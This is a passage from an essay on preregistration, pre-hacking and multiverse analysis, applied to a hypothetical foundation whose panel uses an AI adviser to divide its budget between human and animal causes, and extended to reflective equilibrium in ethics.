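Cummins and colleagues have not published a measured accuracy rate for RegCheck. Their impression from testing it is that it is generally very accurate and catches departures that members of their team missed, but they warn that it makes errors in both directions and advise users to verify everything. Its accuracy is hard to measure because experts disagree about what counts as a departure. They plan to test whether RegCheck agrees with human raters at least as well as the raters agree with each other, and whether it finds inconsistencies they plant in artificial documents.

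Even a perfectly accurate tool of this kind would compare only documents. It could not find a test that the researchers ran but never mentioned, and it could detect few departures from a vague plan. It might have helped with the Protzko article if someone had first located the right plan.

### When the foundation's adviser disappears

Suppose the foundation's panel has finished two of its four rounds when the company that runs the AI adviser withdraws the registered model. Animal welfare currently gets 10% of the budget, and the median vote in the second round was to give it 18%.

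The panel could stop there, which would keep any new adviser from influencing it. But the trustees would still have to decide what the result was. If they adopt the latest vote, animals get 18%, and if they treat the process as unfinished, the share stays at 10%. The difference is $3.2 million a year, and everyone knows which cause gains from which decision. Stopping is neutral only if the plan already specifies which result applies. Stopping may also cut off members who were still changing their minds.

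Alternatively, the plan could name a replacement model, specifying a dated version and the same standing instructions. The trustees would choose it before anyone voted, and could try both models on the twelve arguments first. A rule such as "the company's recommended successor" is weaker, because nobody can try a model that does not exist yet. Even a named replacement may lean differently from the original, as the two Claude models in Gao and Xiao's experiment did when they chose a measure of market efficiency. If the panel's median jumped in the third round, nobody could be sure whether the arguments or the new adviser had moved it. Before continuing, the panel could ask the replacement the questions from the first two rounds to see where its answers differed.

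If the plan has no rule, the trustees must use their judgment. They might find a better adviser than one they had listed a year earlier, and Lakens would count the withdrawal as an unforeseen event. But they would be choosing after two votes, so a trustee who thinks 18% is too high could argue for the model that has been in use longest, and one who thinks it too low could argue for the newest, each with good reasons. Rubin's question applies here too, since nobody can say which model they would have picked if the median had fallen to 6%. They could reduce the problem by letting an outsider who had seen neither the votes nor the transcripts choose the new model. This borrows from blind analysis, in which researchers settle their methods before they can see the real results.

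A named replacement is the best of these responses for an event this predictable. The foundation could also avoid most of the risk by registering an open-weight model, which it can download and keep, though it might have to accept a less capable adviser. That would protect it from unannounced changes as well. Cummins and colleagues warn that companies can alter the models behind their chat products without telling users, so the panel's adviser might change partway through the four rounds.

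### A public log and an auditor

In *Best Laid Plans*, Willroth and Atherton (2024) argue that a preregistration stays useful despite departures if researchers document them well, but they find that most psychologists report departures unsystematically or not at all. The foundation could require a dated public entry for every departure before the next vote. For the withdrawn model, the entry would include the company's notice, the replacements the trustees considered and their reasons for choosing one. A reason recorded before the third round can't have been invented to justify that round's result, although it could still be a response to the results of the first two. The foundation should keep the vote totals in the log sealed until the end, since members who see the median may drift toward it.

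The log must also include every exchange with the original adviser. Outsiders can no longer test that model, so the transcripts are the only evidence of how it treated the two causes.

An independent auditor would compare the log and the transcripts with the plan. A tool like RegCheck could do a first pass, and a simple script would be enough for entries such as the model version and the number of rounds. The auditor would be most useful for finding unlogged departures, which the trustees might not have noticed or might prefer not to mention. She should not be one of the trustees or depend on them for future work.

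The auditor would also need some power to act, because the reviewers who raised the missing pilot information in the Protzko case could not stop the journal from publishing. The plan could allow her to suspend the result until the panel had corrected the record or voted again. But that would give whichever side lost the vote a reason to search for trivial violations. The trustees should therefore list in advance the departures that would suspend the result, such as an undisclosed change of model, and have the auditor only record minor ones, such as a round that started a day late.

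## Plans chosen for the result they will give

A public log and an independent auditor can hold the foundation's trustees to their plan, but they don't control how the trustees choose it. Similarly, a researcher whose plan settles every choice before she sees her data may have made those choices with a result in mind. Pre-hacking means choosing a plan because it will probably give a wanted result, then following it faithfully. An auditor who compared the plan with the finished study would find nothing wrong.

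### Maziarz's case against the perfect plan

The philosopher Maziarz argues that pre-hacking would keep published findings unreliable even if every preregistration were ideal. He says journal editors prefer significant results at first, but once a few are in print, an article that contradicts them becomes more attractive. A researcher may therefore want a positive, null or reversed result, depending on what others have published. In pharmacology, early replications contradict the original finding more often than chance would predict.

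His other premise is that results depend on choices that researchers can defend either way. By one count, there are nearly 7,000 ways to analyze a single kind of brain-imaging experiment, and they gave substantially different results. Researchers who know their field also have some idea which way a choice will push the result. For example, the usual method of fitting a line to data gives extreme cases more influence than a common alternative. Someone who suspects that a treatment works best in extreme cases can plan to use the usual method without being asked why.

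From these premises, Maziarz concludes that researchers can search for publishable results by varying their plans instead of their analyses. A drug company could enrol only the patients most likely to benefit. In the 2001 trial of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, all the patients had tumours with unusually high levels of HER2, the protein the drug targets, and the benefit was large. A later trial in patients without high levels found no significant benefit. A company could also compare its drug with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics the drug's side effects. Some older antihistamines cause a dry mouth, so patients who notice this may guess they are getting the drug and report feeling better.

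The trastuzumab trial is a weak example of an improper plan, because giving a drug to the patients it should help is good medicine. Its result would mislead only readers who thought it applied to all breast cancer. The choice of placebo is more troubling, because it can make a drug look better without making anyone healthier.

A field can go wrong even if nobody chooses a plan for the result it will give. If 20 teams faithfully preregister tests of an effect that does not exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get a false positive. If journals also reward teams for differing from earlier work, the field can fill with careful, preregistered studies that contradict one another.

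### How much a design can change the answer

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) directly measured how a study's design affects its result. They asked 45 research teams to design an online experiment on whether competition changes moral behaviour, then randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments. Some teams measured cheating, others donations to charity or generosity to other participants. Overall, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Eight designs showed a harmful effect with p below 0.05, two showed a beneficial one, and 35 showed neither.

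Chance explains only part of this spread. When Huber and colleagues analyzed every experiment in the same way, they estimated that the true effect had a standard deviation of 0.169 across designs. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 30% of such designs would show competition improving behaviour, however many people took part. The teams' ratings of the quality of one another's designs did not predict the results. A reviewer who approved only good designs would therefore have done little to stop someone from choosing a design for the result it would give.

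Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, put this experiment together with others that isolate one source of variation. They use a factor H:

H = √((σ² + τ²) / σ²)

Here σ is the ordinary sampling error of a study and τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across designs. H is 1 if the design makes no difference. If H is 2, a researcher should double her margin of error when she wants to draw a conclusion about her hypothesis in general, not just about her own design.

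Across 11 estimates, H for design ranged from 1.92 to 10.44, with a median of 3.36. For studies that varied only the population, the median H was 1.08. The design figures are uncertain because all 11 estimates come from two papers. The population figure may be too low because most of those studies used Western students. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) repeat this caveat in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*.

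Even the lowest design figure would make a large difference. If a hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true and a study has a 90% chance of detecting the effect, a significant result raises the probability that the hypothesis is true to 88.5% when H is 1. When H is 2, the same result raises the probability that the hypothesis holds in general to only 49.2%. Preregistration changes neither figure, because it fixes one design and leaves the others untried.

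### What a plan still prevents

Maziarz accepts that an ideal plan keeps p-values valid, which limits what a pre-hacker can do. If an effect is absent under every design, the pre-hacker has a 5% chance of a false positive whichever design she preregisters. To get a better chance of a positive result, she needs a design in which the effect is real or something else imitates it.

Her choice is also easier to criticize than p-hacking, because readers can see that a trial enrolled only certain patients or used a sugar pill, and other teams can then try a different design. Readers cannot see that a researcher measured a dozen outcomes and dropped 11. Maziarz shows that researchers have a motive and an opportunity to pre-hack, but he does not estimate how many do it.

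A pre-hacker must also guess correctly, because she gets only one attempt with real participants. That used to be a considerable safeguard, but AI models have become good at guessing. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the registered plans of recent studies and asked them to forecast the results. The models could not search the web, and the results appeared after their training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers, with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers.

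A researcher who wants to pre-hack can give a model 20 drafts of her plan and file the one with the most favourable forecast. Vivalt did not ask the models to compare rival designs for the same study, but if such forecasts were as accurate as Vivalt's, they would often be good enough to tell apart designs that differ as much as Huber's did. A sceptical reviewer could make the same comparison and ask why the researcher chose the most favourable draft.

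### Rehearsing a reflection

When an AI model does the reflecting, the planners can run the whole procedure beforehand, with the same model, instructions and arguments, and see the result instead of having to predict it.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, found that such a rehearsal could be very informative. They had groups of six AI agents, each playing a Korean citizen, debate policy questions for three rounds. On six of seven questions, the groups reached much the same result whether they had started evenly split or unanimous for either side, so someone who had watched one group would have had a good idea of how the next would finish. The debate itself contributed little, since in five of the six models tested, agents who saw only their own earlier remarks reached nearly the same average result.

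In the experiment, about half the agents changed sides, but far fewer did when the experimenters added one line restating each agent's starting position. If the foundation replaced its nine panel members with AI agents, a trustee who liked the current 10% for animals could steer the outcome by adding such a line to the plan. The line would look like a reasonable way to keep each agent consistent.

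Human panels are much harder to simulate in advance. Jang and colleagues built agents from the records of 498 people surveyed for a 2017 deliberation about two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the human panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) reports that all five leading models it examined failed a test of whether AI personas revise their beliefs as people do. The trustees would probably learn little from simulating their panel's nine members, though asking a model to forecast the panel's vote might work better than having it play each member.

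An invented example shows how much a trustee could gain by rehearsing with an AI panel. Suppose the result depends on the setup and averages 20% for animals, with a standard deviation of five points. A trustee who wants a low figure rehearses 20 setups and proposes the one with the lowest result. The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so she can expect about 10.7%. That moves $3.7 million a year from animals to people, even though everyone then follows her plan exactly. If half the variance came from randomness in the model's answers, the official run would average about 15.3%, and she would keep half of her gain.

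### What a timestamp can't prove

A date on a plan shows that the plan existed by then, but not what its author already knew. Yamada (2018), in *How to Crack Pre-registration*, describes researchers who finish an experiment, register it as if they had not yet run it, and then report the results. Journals cannot detect this, because anyone can change the date on a data file by resetting a computer's clock. A researcher could also register many nearly identical studies and report only the successful ones. Reviewers would miss this unless they looked up all her registrations. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* predicts that such practices will spread if registration becomes a goal in itself, for example because it earns a badge.

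Yamada thinks these tricks waste a lot of research, so they suit well-funded laboratories. A rehearsal with an AI model costs little and leaves no trace outside the account used to run it.

The trustees may also have innocent reasons for a rehearsal. They need to know that their script works, and trying a replacement model on the twelve arguments is a sensible precaution in case the company withdraws the first model. But they also learn from the trial which conclusion the replacement is likely to favor. They could avoid most of this problem by testing the script and the models on a different question, such as how to divide a budget between museums and parks. They would still find most faults in the script, but would learn much less about the result the procedure will give about animals.

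### Disclosure, joint authorship and lotteries

One remedy is to disclose every trial run. In Vaccaro's template for experiments on AI agents, researchers report how many prompt versions they tried, which models they tested and whether early results influenced their hypotheses. They must also confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Holzmeister and colleagues, who call pre-hacking through pilot studies "design hacking", say researchers should ideally preregister before running any pilots. The foundation could do the same by filing a short plan for its trials and running them all through one account with a public log. That would deal with careless rehearsal, but a trustee could still rehearse at home and not disclose it. Vaccaro acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier.

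Joint authorship can work even if the authors are dishonest. If a trustee who favours animals and one who favours people must both approve the plan, each will resist anything that obviously helps the other. This works well while neither can predict the result. Once both can rehearse, each knows how every clause affects the result, and they may bargain over the percentage while appearing to discuss the order of the arguments. The bargain might be fair, but they could have struck it without a panel. If only one of them rehearses, the other may sign a biased plan that looks neutral.

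A lottery makes rehearsal less useful. Huber and colleagues received 95 designs and drew 50 at random, so no team could be sure that its design would count. Each side could nominate ten procedures, and the foundation could publish the list and then draw one at random. A trustee who had rehearsed all 20 would know the range of likely results but not which one she would get. She could still nominate ten procedures that favour her cause, but the other side could do the same. But $40 million a year would then depend partly on luck. If the 20 procedures gave results from 8% to 30%, the trustees would have good reason to want to see all 20 results before acting on one.

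### Running every defensible version

In a multiverse analysis of data, researchers list the defensible options for each choice, run every combination and report the whole spread of results. Vaccaro's 2,430 versions of the anchoring experiment are one example. Holzmeister and colleagues recommend preregistering the list, because otherwise a researcher could pick which choices to vary.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for multiverse value, to show where a reported result falls in such a spread. It is the probability that an analysis path, meaning one complete set of analytic choices, would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers other data that might have turned up. An m-value keeps the data fixed and considers other analyses that someone might have run:

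m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

Here t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones. The formula doubles the smaller tail probability because a result can be unusually high or unusually low. If researchers picked their analyses at random, 5% of reported results would have an m-value below 0.05.

Calculating an m-value requires a large sample of defensible analyses. Miao and colleagues' method, Agentic Bootstrap, collects these analyses from AI agents. Some agents hold opposing beliefs, like those in their experiment, and others take no side. The method keeps every model that passes review, and the m-value is twice the share of these models whose results are at least as extreme as the reported result, in the same direction. For the question of immigration and support for welfare, the sample was the 4,392 models mentioned earlier and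 cost about $100.

Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with this sample. Of the human analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%, and 1.8% fell in the most extreme 1%. Among statistically significant analyses, 40% of the human ones fell in the most extreme 5%, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

They regard this as consistent with substantial selective reporting. Another possible explanation is that the agents explored too narrow a range. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because the sample lacks similar ones. Either way, an analysis that a researcher picked for its result will still look unusual even if she registered it a year in advance, so the m-value can expose a choice that a timestamp can't.

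The method can't vary a study's design. Agents can reanalyze the trastuzumab trial in thousands of ways, but they can't enrol different patients. Testing different designs requires running the experiment many times, as Huber and colleagues did with 18,123 people. With an AI panel, the foundation could vary the design too and rerun everything.

### Screening the options before the results exist

Agents in Miao's method choose analyses while looking at their earlier results. Gao and Xiao's method, agentic multiverse analysis, separates choosing analyses from running them. After the system has reproduced a published result, one agent lists the choices open to an analyst. A second agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, based on whether it is theoretically justified, statistically sound and different enough from the others. This agent also decides which significance test will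 count. A third agent runs the combinations only after these decisions are made, and a fourth checks its code.

Gao and Xiao applied the method to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 per study. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. In one study, all 216 combinations of options gave an effect in the published direction, but it was typically about half as large as the published effect. The effect was significant in 58% of the combinations that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used another valid definition. Readers of the original article would not have known how much the result depended on that definition.

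The ratings depend on which model makes them. When a model from another company repeated the work, the two models agreed on 221 of 334 matching options and on the overall verdict for six of the ten studies. Gao and Xiao note that an option nobody proposes has no effect on the result. In one study, the second model did not propose an adjustment that the first had applied throughout, and it found that the conclusion held in 46% of combinations, compared with 10% for the first.

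### An m-value for the foundation

Suppose the foundation has an AI panel consider its question, and one trustee reports that a procedure she designed gave a result of 32% for animals. To find out how unusual this is, the other trustees list 300 procedures that seem defensible and run them all. The procedures differ in their instructions, the order of the arguments and the wording of the question.

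| Share for animals | All 300 procedures | After excluding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 15 | 5 |
| 10% to 14% | 60 | 20 |
| 15% to 19% | 90 | 40 |
| 20% to 24% | 80 | 80 |
| 25% to 31% | 49 | 49 |
| 32% or more | 6 | 6 |

Six of the 300 procedures give 32% or more, so m = 2 × 6/300 = 0.04. The trustee's result is among the most extreme 5%, and the others can fairly ask why she chose that procedure. She may have a good answer. If hers was one of only six in which the panel learned how many hens a grant would affect, the unusual result might be the best informed.

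She might also object to the list of procedures. In 100 of them, the trustees asked what share should go to people, and she argues that this wording treats human health as the normal use of the money. All 100 gave animals less than 20%. If the trustees exclude these 100, m rises to 2 × 6/200 = 0.06, and her result is no longer in the most extreme 5%. The median also rises, from between 15% and 19% to between 20% and 24%.

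Someone therefore has to decide which procedures are defensible, and a person who controls the list can pre-hack the multiverse much as she could a single plan. Gao and Xiao's safeguard is to settle the list before any results exist, but this protects the foundation less, because the trustees can often guess which result an option favors and can rehearse the options they can't guess. The trustees also have few shared standards for deciding whether a wording is biased against hens, whereas statisticians can appeal to such standards when they call a test invalid.

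Even if everyone accepted the list, the trustees would still need a rule for turning the spread of results into a decision. A scientist can report that the answer depends on the method and leave the question open, but the foundation has to divide its money. It could adopt the median, which counts each procedure equally and so gives extra weight to any approach that appears on the list in many similar versions. Or it could decide that results this varied don't justify a change and stay at 10%. The trustees would have to choose between these rules before running any of the 300 procedures.

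## Why revising a view after seeing where it leads can be legitimate in ethics

Moral philosophers often revise a principle after seeing its implications, and most of them think they should. Preregistration treats any choice a researcher makes after seeing her results as suspect. By that standard, a trustee who gave up a moral principle because she disliked its implications would be cheating.

### Dropping a principle because of what it implies

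A p-value of 0.30 gives a psychologist no reason to think she chose the wrong test, and trying other tests raises her false-positive rate by an amount she can often calculate.

The implications of a moral principle are part of the evidence for or against it. Suppose a trustee of a charitable foundation believes that it should relieve as much pain as it can, counting equal pains equally whoever feels them. She realizes that this would mean closing a programme that saves children from a painless but fatal illness and spending the money on better housing for hens. She is sure that would be wrong. She could give up the principle, decide that her conviction about the children is a prejudice, or look for a better principle, for example that death is also a harm, and a greater one the more good life it takes away. This new principle explains her judgment about the children and has further implications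 she can examine, such as that killing a young animal usually does more harm than killing an old one.

This back-and-forth between principles and judgments is the method of reflective equilibrium. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, trace it to Nelson Goodman, who proposed it as a way to justify rules of inference, and John Rawls later named it and brought it into ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls starts from considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. In the wide version of the method, which Rawls and Norman Daniels favour, a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and relevant theories from other subjects. She may revise any of her views, including a conviction as firm as opposition to racial discrimination,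 which counts only as a "provisional fixed point".

A plan that fixed the trustee's principles would forbid this kind of revision. If she had registered "equal pains count equally, and nothing else counts" as her standard for the budget, she would have to close the children's programme or report a deviation. A plan that fixed her judgments instead, by protecting the programme whatever the arguments, would also conflict with reflective equilibrium. T. M. Scanlon argues that this method is incompatible with singling out any class of judgments or principles in advance as already justified.

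Critics think the method permits too much. Peter Singer calls it "close to vacuous", because its defenders treat every objection as one more thing to consider. In practice, a trustee who drops a principle because it threatens a charity she founded could describe what she did in the same words as a trustee who has found a real counterexample. Rawls's requirement that she have nothing to gain would rule out her judgment, but only if she or someone else noticed the conflict of interest.

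### What a preregistration is for

Whether a dated plan could help moral reflection depends on why such plans help in science, and researchers disagree about the reason. Lakens and Mayo think preregistration helps because it lets other people judge how severely a researcher tested her claim.

A test can be severe even if the hypothesis is chosen after seeing the data. In *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, Mayo gives the example of searching a DNA database for a match with a criminal's DNA. The match both picks out the suspect and counts as evidence against him, which is fine if false matches are rare enough. If the test wrongly matches one innocent person in a billion, a search of a million innocent people has about a 0.1% chance of producing a false match. If it wrongly matches one in a million, the chance is about 63%.

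Some statisticians don't think error rates should affect how researchers interpret results. According to the likelihood principle, the evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis. It therefore makes no difference whether a researcher planned to stop at 60 participants or stopped there because she liked the result. Mayo thinks this view is in tension with calls for preregistration.

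In 2018, Brian Nosek and colleagues also argued for preregistration on the grounds that it separates predictions from explanations devised after the fact. Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, connects this with an old debate about whether data support a theory more when the theory predicted them than when someone built the theory to fit them. Timing alone can't be what matters. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it, but scientists still counted it as strong support because Einstein had not used it to construct the theory.

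Choi says supporters of preregistration often seem to assume that data used to build a theory can't support it at all, a view most philosophers of science reject. Weaker views treat successful prediction as a sign of some other virtue:

- Patrick Maher thinks it shows that a method is reliable. If one person correctly predicts 99 coin flips and another writes them down afterwards, only the first has given us a reason to trust her about the hundredth. A registry helps because it also records the predictions that failed.
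- John Worrall asks whether someone needed the data to fill in a detail of the theory. Philip Gosse, a creationist, reconciled fossils with a young Earth by saying that God had created the fossils too. His account fits them perfectly, but they give nobody else a reason to become a creationist.

Choi argues that each of these views supports preregistration, for slightly different reasons.

Other researchers doubt that timing matters much. As Maziarz summarizes their views, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that credible results come from theories that explain phenomena well, not from the correct use of statistical tests. Rubin (2020) argues that readers don't need to know whether a researcher made her choices before or after seeing the data, if she can show her integrity in other ways.

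### Which of these reasons apply without an error rate

Severity is the hardest to carry over to ethics, because nobody knows the panel's error rate. Maher's reason is also hard to carry over, because the foundation has no list of past moral conclusions that everyone knows to be correct. The part of Lakens and Mayo's case that still applies is that a record lets others examine and criticize a change. If a trustee held a principle in March, learned in April what it would cost her favourite charity and dropped it in May, her colleagues can use the record to ask her why.

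Worrall's question works better because it doesn't require an error rate. The trustee who decides that death is a harm has a principle that applies to many cases besides the one that troubled her. Another trustee might keep "equal pains count equally" but add "except for the pains of birds". The exception removes the unwelcome implication, as Gosse's account removed the problem of the fossils, but it gives people who don't already share her view no reason to accept it. Often a colleague could see the difference by reading the two principles. When the difference is less clear, it would help to know whether the trustee added the exception before or after she saw the principle's unwelcome implication. Choi makes a similar point about immature fields of science, where it is often hard to tell whether a researcher derived a detail from theory or fitted it to the data.

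Reflective equilibrium has its own rule against counting the same support twice. Daniels requires that the wider theories supporting a principle have some basis other than the judgments the principle was meant to fit. Suppose someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle that says so. She then defends the principle with the theory that nobody is responsible for their choices, so nobody deserves to be badly off. If she believes that theory only because of her original conviction, it gives the principle no additional support.

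Nosek's distinction is also useful here. A principle built to fit ten cases will fit those ten, so a better test is whether it fits an eleventh. But someone who likes the principle may bend her judgment of the new case to suit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to use the public's judgments about cases, because the public hasn't formed them to fit a philosopher's principle. The foundation could set aside some cases while the panel develops its principles, then ask outsiders about those cases. The panel could still reject the outsiders' judgments, but it would have to explain why.

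Szollosi and Rubin's view is the easiest to apply to ethics, since a good moral argument is no worse for being thought of late. But it relies on people being able to report their reasoning openly, and a trustee, like the participants in Norton's hiring experiments, can't disclose a shift she hasn't noticed. A record of when each reason was introduced would show other people where to look for such shifts, though a late date is not itself evidence against a reason. Each panel member could file her starting principles without being bound by them, and explain any later change in writing.

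### When no fact singles out one procedure

Even with good records, the trustees have to choose a procedure for revising their views. Carlsmith argues that there may be no fact about which procedure is right. If idealizing subjectivism is true, values have no independent standard like the one the correct time provides for clocks.

He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She would call that brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. Saying that her idealized self should have full information doesn't help, because the question is whether the novel's effect on her counts as learning. The views she ends up with could also depend on the order in which she reads books or has experiences, even if she eventually gets through all of them.

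If she chooses the procedure she prefers now, she relies on preferences about procedures that may conflict or be mistaken, and it isn't obvious why they should overrule the rest of what she cares about. If she chooses the procedure her idealized self would endorse, her reasoning is circular, because she needs a procedure to find out what that self would endorse. This test is also too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

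Carlsmith allows that many procedures might converge, or at least agree in rejecting some options. Where they don't, he thinks a person has to decide for herself how much authority to give each one. If he is right, the trustees can't defend their plan as the way to discover their true values. He also thinks a person can reasonably question a procedure because it would make her give up something she cherishes. A trustee who has bound herself in advance can no longer act on such doubts. But if people partly create their values by choosing, committing to a plan could be a legitimate way to create them.

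The same difficulty affects a proposal by Bentham's Bulldog for what AIs should do if there are no moral facts. The AIs would act like a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. If one form of reflection led 50% of people to want the greatest total welfare and another led only 30% to want it, someone would have to decide which form to use when allocating seats.

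### Open-minded and conservative reflection

Gloor, who shares many of Carlsmith's doubts, thinks the right time to commit depends on the person. Someone with an open-minded reflection strategy tries to learn as much as possible before forming convictions, while someone with a conservative strategy already has convictions and protects them as she thinks about the rest. Most people fall in between, and Gloor advises nearly everyone against either extreme. Even an open-minded strategy has to become more conservative toward the end, or it would never produce an answer. Gloor thinks that moral realism is probably false and that there is no single right moment to commit. If moral realism were true, the right moment would be when the person could see the correct answer.

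An open-minded trustee would therefore want the plan to fix little beyond the procedure, while a conservative one would want it to protect certain conclusions, as the foundation's plan does by keeping the share for animals between 5% and 50%. Each has reason to be wary of the other's plan. Gloor points out that a person who is unsure of her values mostly stands to gain from reflection, while one who is confident could lose something she thinks worth fighting for. Trusting a procedure over one's own convictions is also a commitment, so even a plan that left every conclusion open would not be neutral between the two trustees.

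### How much the endpoint depends on the path

Philosophers have begun to use computer models to study how far the outcome of reflective equilibrium depends on where a person starts and what she does along the way. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, represent her views as a set of commitments C and a theory T, and score each combination as follows:

Z = α_A·A + α_S·S + α_F·F

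In the score, A measures how well the theory accounts for a person's current commitments, S how systematic the theory is (how much follows from how few principles), and F how faithful the current commitments are to the ones she began with. The weights on A, S and F add up to 1. The model finds the best theory for her current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops and that no step lowers the score.

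In *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Freivogel (2023) applies the model to the trolley cases. The modeled person starts out believing that a bystander may turn the trolley but must not push the man off the bridge, and that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. She then considers the principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing another. With weights of 0.55 for A, 0.35 for S and 0.10 for F, she adopts the principle and reverses her judgment about turning the trolley.

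The choice of weights can change which option scores higher. Suppose a trustee can keep a simple principle and abandon a judgment (A = 1, S = 0.9, F = 0.5), or keep the judgment and complicate the principle (A = 1, S = 0.5, F = 1). With Freivogel's weights, keeping the simple principle scores 0.915 and keeping the judgment scores 0.825. If she swaps the weights on S and F, the scores become 0.815 and 0.95. A heavy weight on F is close to what Gloor means by a conservative strategy. A trustee who chose the weights could therefore favour one answer without mentioning it.

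Freivogel also ran the model on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, with two starting points for each. The process did not lead to a unique endpoint, but it did increase agreement. Endpoints differed partly because the starting points differed, and partly because the model picks at random when two revisions score equally well. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several conflicting views without justifying every view.

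Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, are more pessimistic. In their model, ten simulated agents consider cases one at a time, and each case is a string of yes-or-no features. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Suppose an agent accepts anything that differs from YYYN in at most one feature, and then meets NYYY, which it has an intuition to accept. It could make either NYYN or YYYY its new central case, and both rules would accept NYYY. But only the rule centred on NYYN would also accept NNYN. The agent could also change the limit, ignore the intuition or postpone the case.

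By default, the agents tended to diverge. They were more likely to agree when Baumgaertner and Lassiter gave them the same starting rule, intuitions and way of resolving conflicts, but even agents with a great deal in common could still reach different views.

The models may disagree partly because of how they treat earlier judgments. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents never reconsider a case they have accepted or rejected, so an early choice limits every later one. In Freivogel's model, as in Rawls's account, any judgment can change. Neither model shows how often real people would diverge, since the simulated agents never talk to each other and most of the arguments and intuitions are random. But the results suggest that the foundation couldn't guarantee a single answer by giving two panels identical instructions, or even identical starting views. Its log could record how each member resolved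 each conflict between a principle and a judgment, so that panels that disagreed could find where their decisions first differed.

### Fixing the procedure and leaving the views free

The foundation's plan suggests a way to combine commitment with revision. It fixes the voting rule, the number of rounds and the adviser, but lets members change their minds about any principle. The trustee who found that her principle would close the children's programme could drop it without deviating from the plan.

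Herstein and Malcai (2024), in *The Procedure of Morality*, defend a distinction of this kind. They hold that a procedural norm concerns how to deal with other norms and is outcome neutral. For example, the rule that a court must be convinced beyond reasonable doubt affects how many people it convicts, but doesn't specify the verdict in any particular case.

Following a neutral procedure can still lead to a wrong act. In one example from Herstein and Malcai, a hospital administrator should follow her ethics committee's advice, but the committee approves a dangerous clinical trial that ought not to go ahead. They argue that her duty to follow the committee and her duty to stop the trial both give her real reasons, and that neither automatically overrides the other. But they also note that administrators who took a committee's advice only when they agreed with it might as well decide by themselves.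 Similarly, the trustees need to accept some results they dislike, though a sufficiently terrible one could justify breaking the plan.

The limits of 5% and 50% reduce the risk of a terrible result, but they do so by putting a moral conclusion into the procedure. A panel persuaded that animals should get 70% could not act on that view. The choice of twelve arguments has a similar effect, since members are less likely to be persuaded by an argument they were not shown.

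The line is hardest to draw when a moral argument is about the rules themselves. Suppose that in the final round five members vote for 10% and four for 50%, so the median is 10%. One of the twelve arguments is that a fair decision must give weight to everyone's view in proportion to their numbers, and most of the panel now finds it convincing. They conclude that the median is unjust because it ignores how far the four are from the five, and that the foundation should use the mean. Switching to the mean, which is 27.8%, would move about $7.1 million a year to animals.

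If the panel may revise only its views, it must keep a voting rule it believes is unjust. If it may also change the rule, members who want more money for animals have a strong incentive to find the argument convincing, and they may not be able to tell whether they were persuaded by the argument or by the $7.1 million. The trustees could apply any rule change only to the next plan. That would remove most of that incentive, but if the argument is sound, animals would lose about $21 million over the three years.

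The plan could instead allow an immediate change if most of the members who would lose by it agree. In this case, at least three of the five who voted for 10% would have to accept the mean. Their consent would be good evidence that the argument had persuaded them, because they would be voting against the result they wanted.

That safeguard fails against a different argument, that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. All nine voters are human, and nobody votes on behalf of the hens. If the argument is right, the amendment rule is also unfair, because it lets the people who hold all the votes decide whether to share them. The trustees could write a further rule, but someone could object to that one too. Carlsmith describes the same problem with procedures that check other procedures, where another check can always be added, so a person has to decide where to stop.

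## Interpretation that remains after the rules are fixed

However many checks the trustees add, someone has to decide what a plan's rules require in each case. The freedom this leaves is called interpretive discretion. Trustees who follow every rule can still use that freedom to favour a result, often without realizing it.

Even after the rules are fixed, people can still use discretion in choices nobody notices, in how they read vague words, in cases the plan did not foresee and in how they interpret the result. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (van Drimmelen, Slagboom and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed evidence of how this happens in science. Van Drimmelen spent six months in each of two research groups in north-western Europe that study end-of-life care. He observed 118 meetings and followed six projects closely, so he could see people carrying out their plans instead of relying on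 their later reports.

### Choices nobody notices

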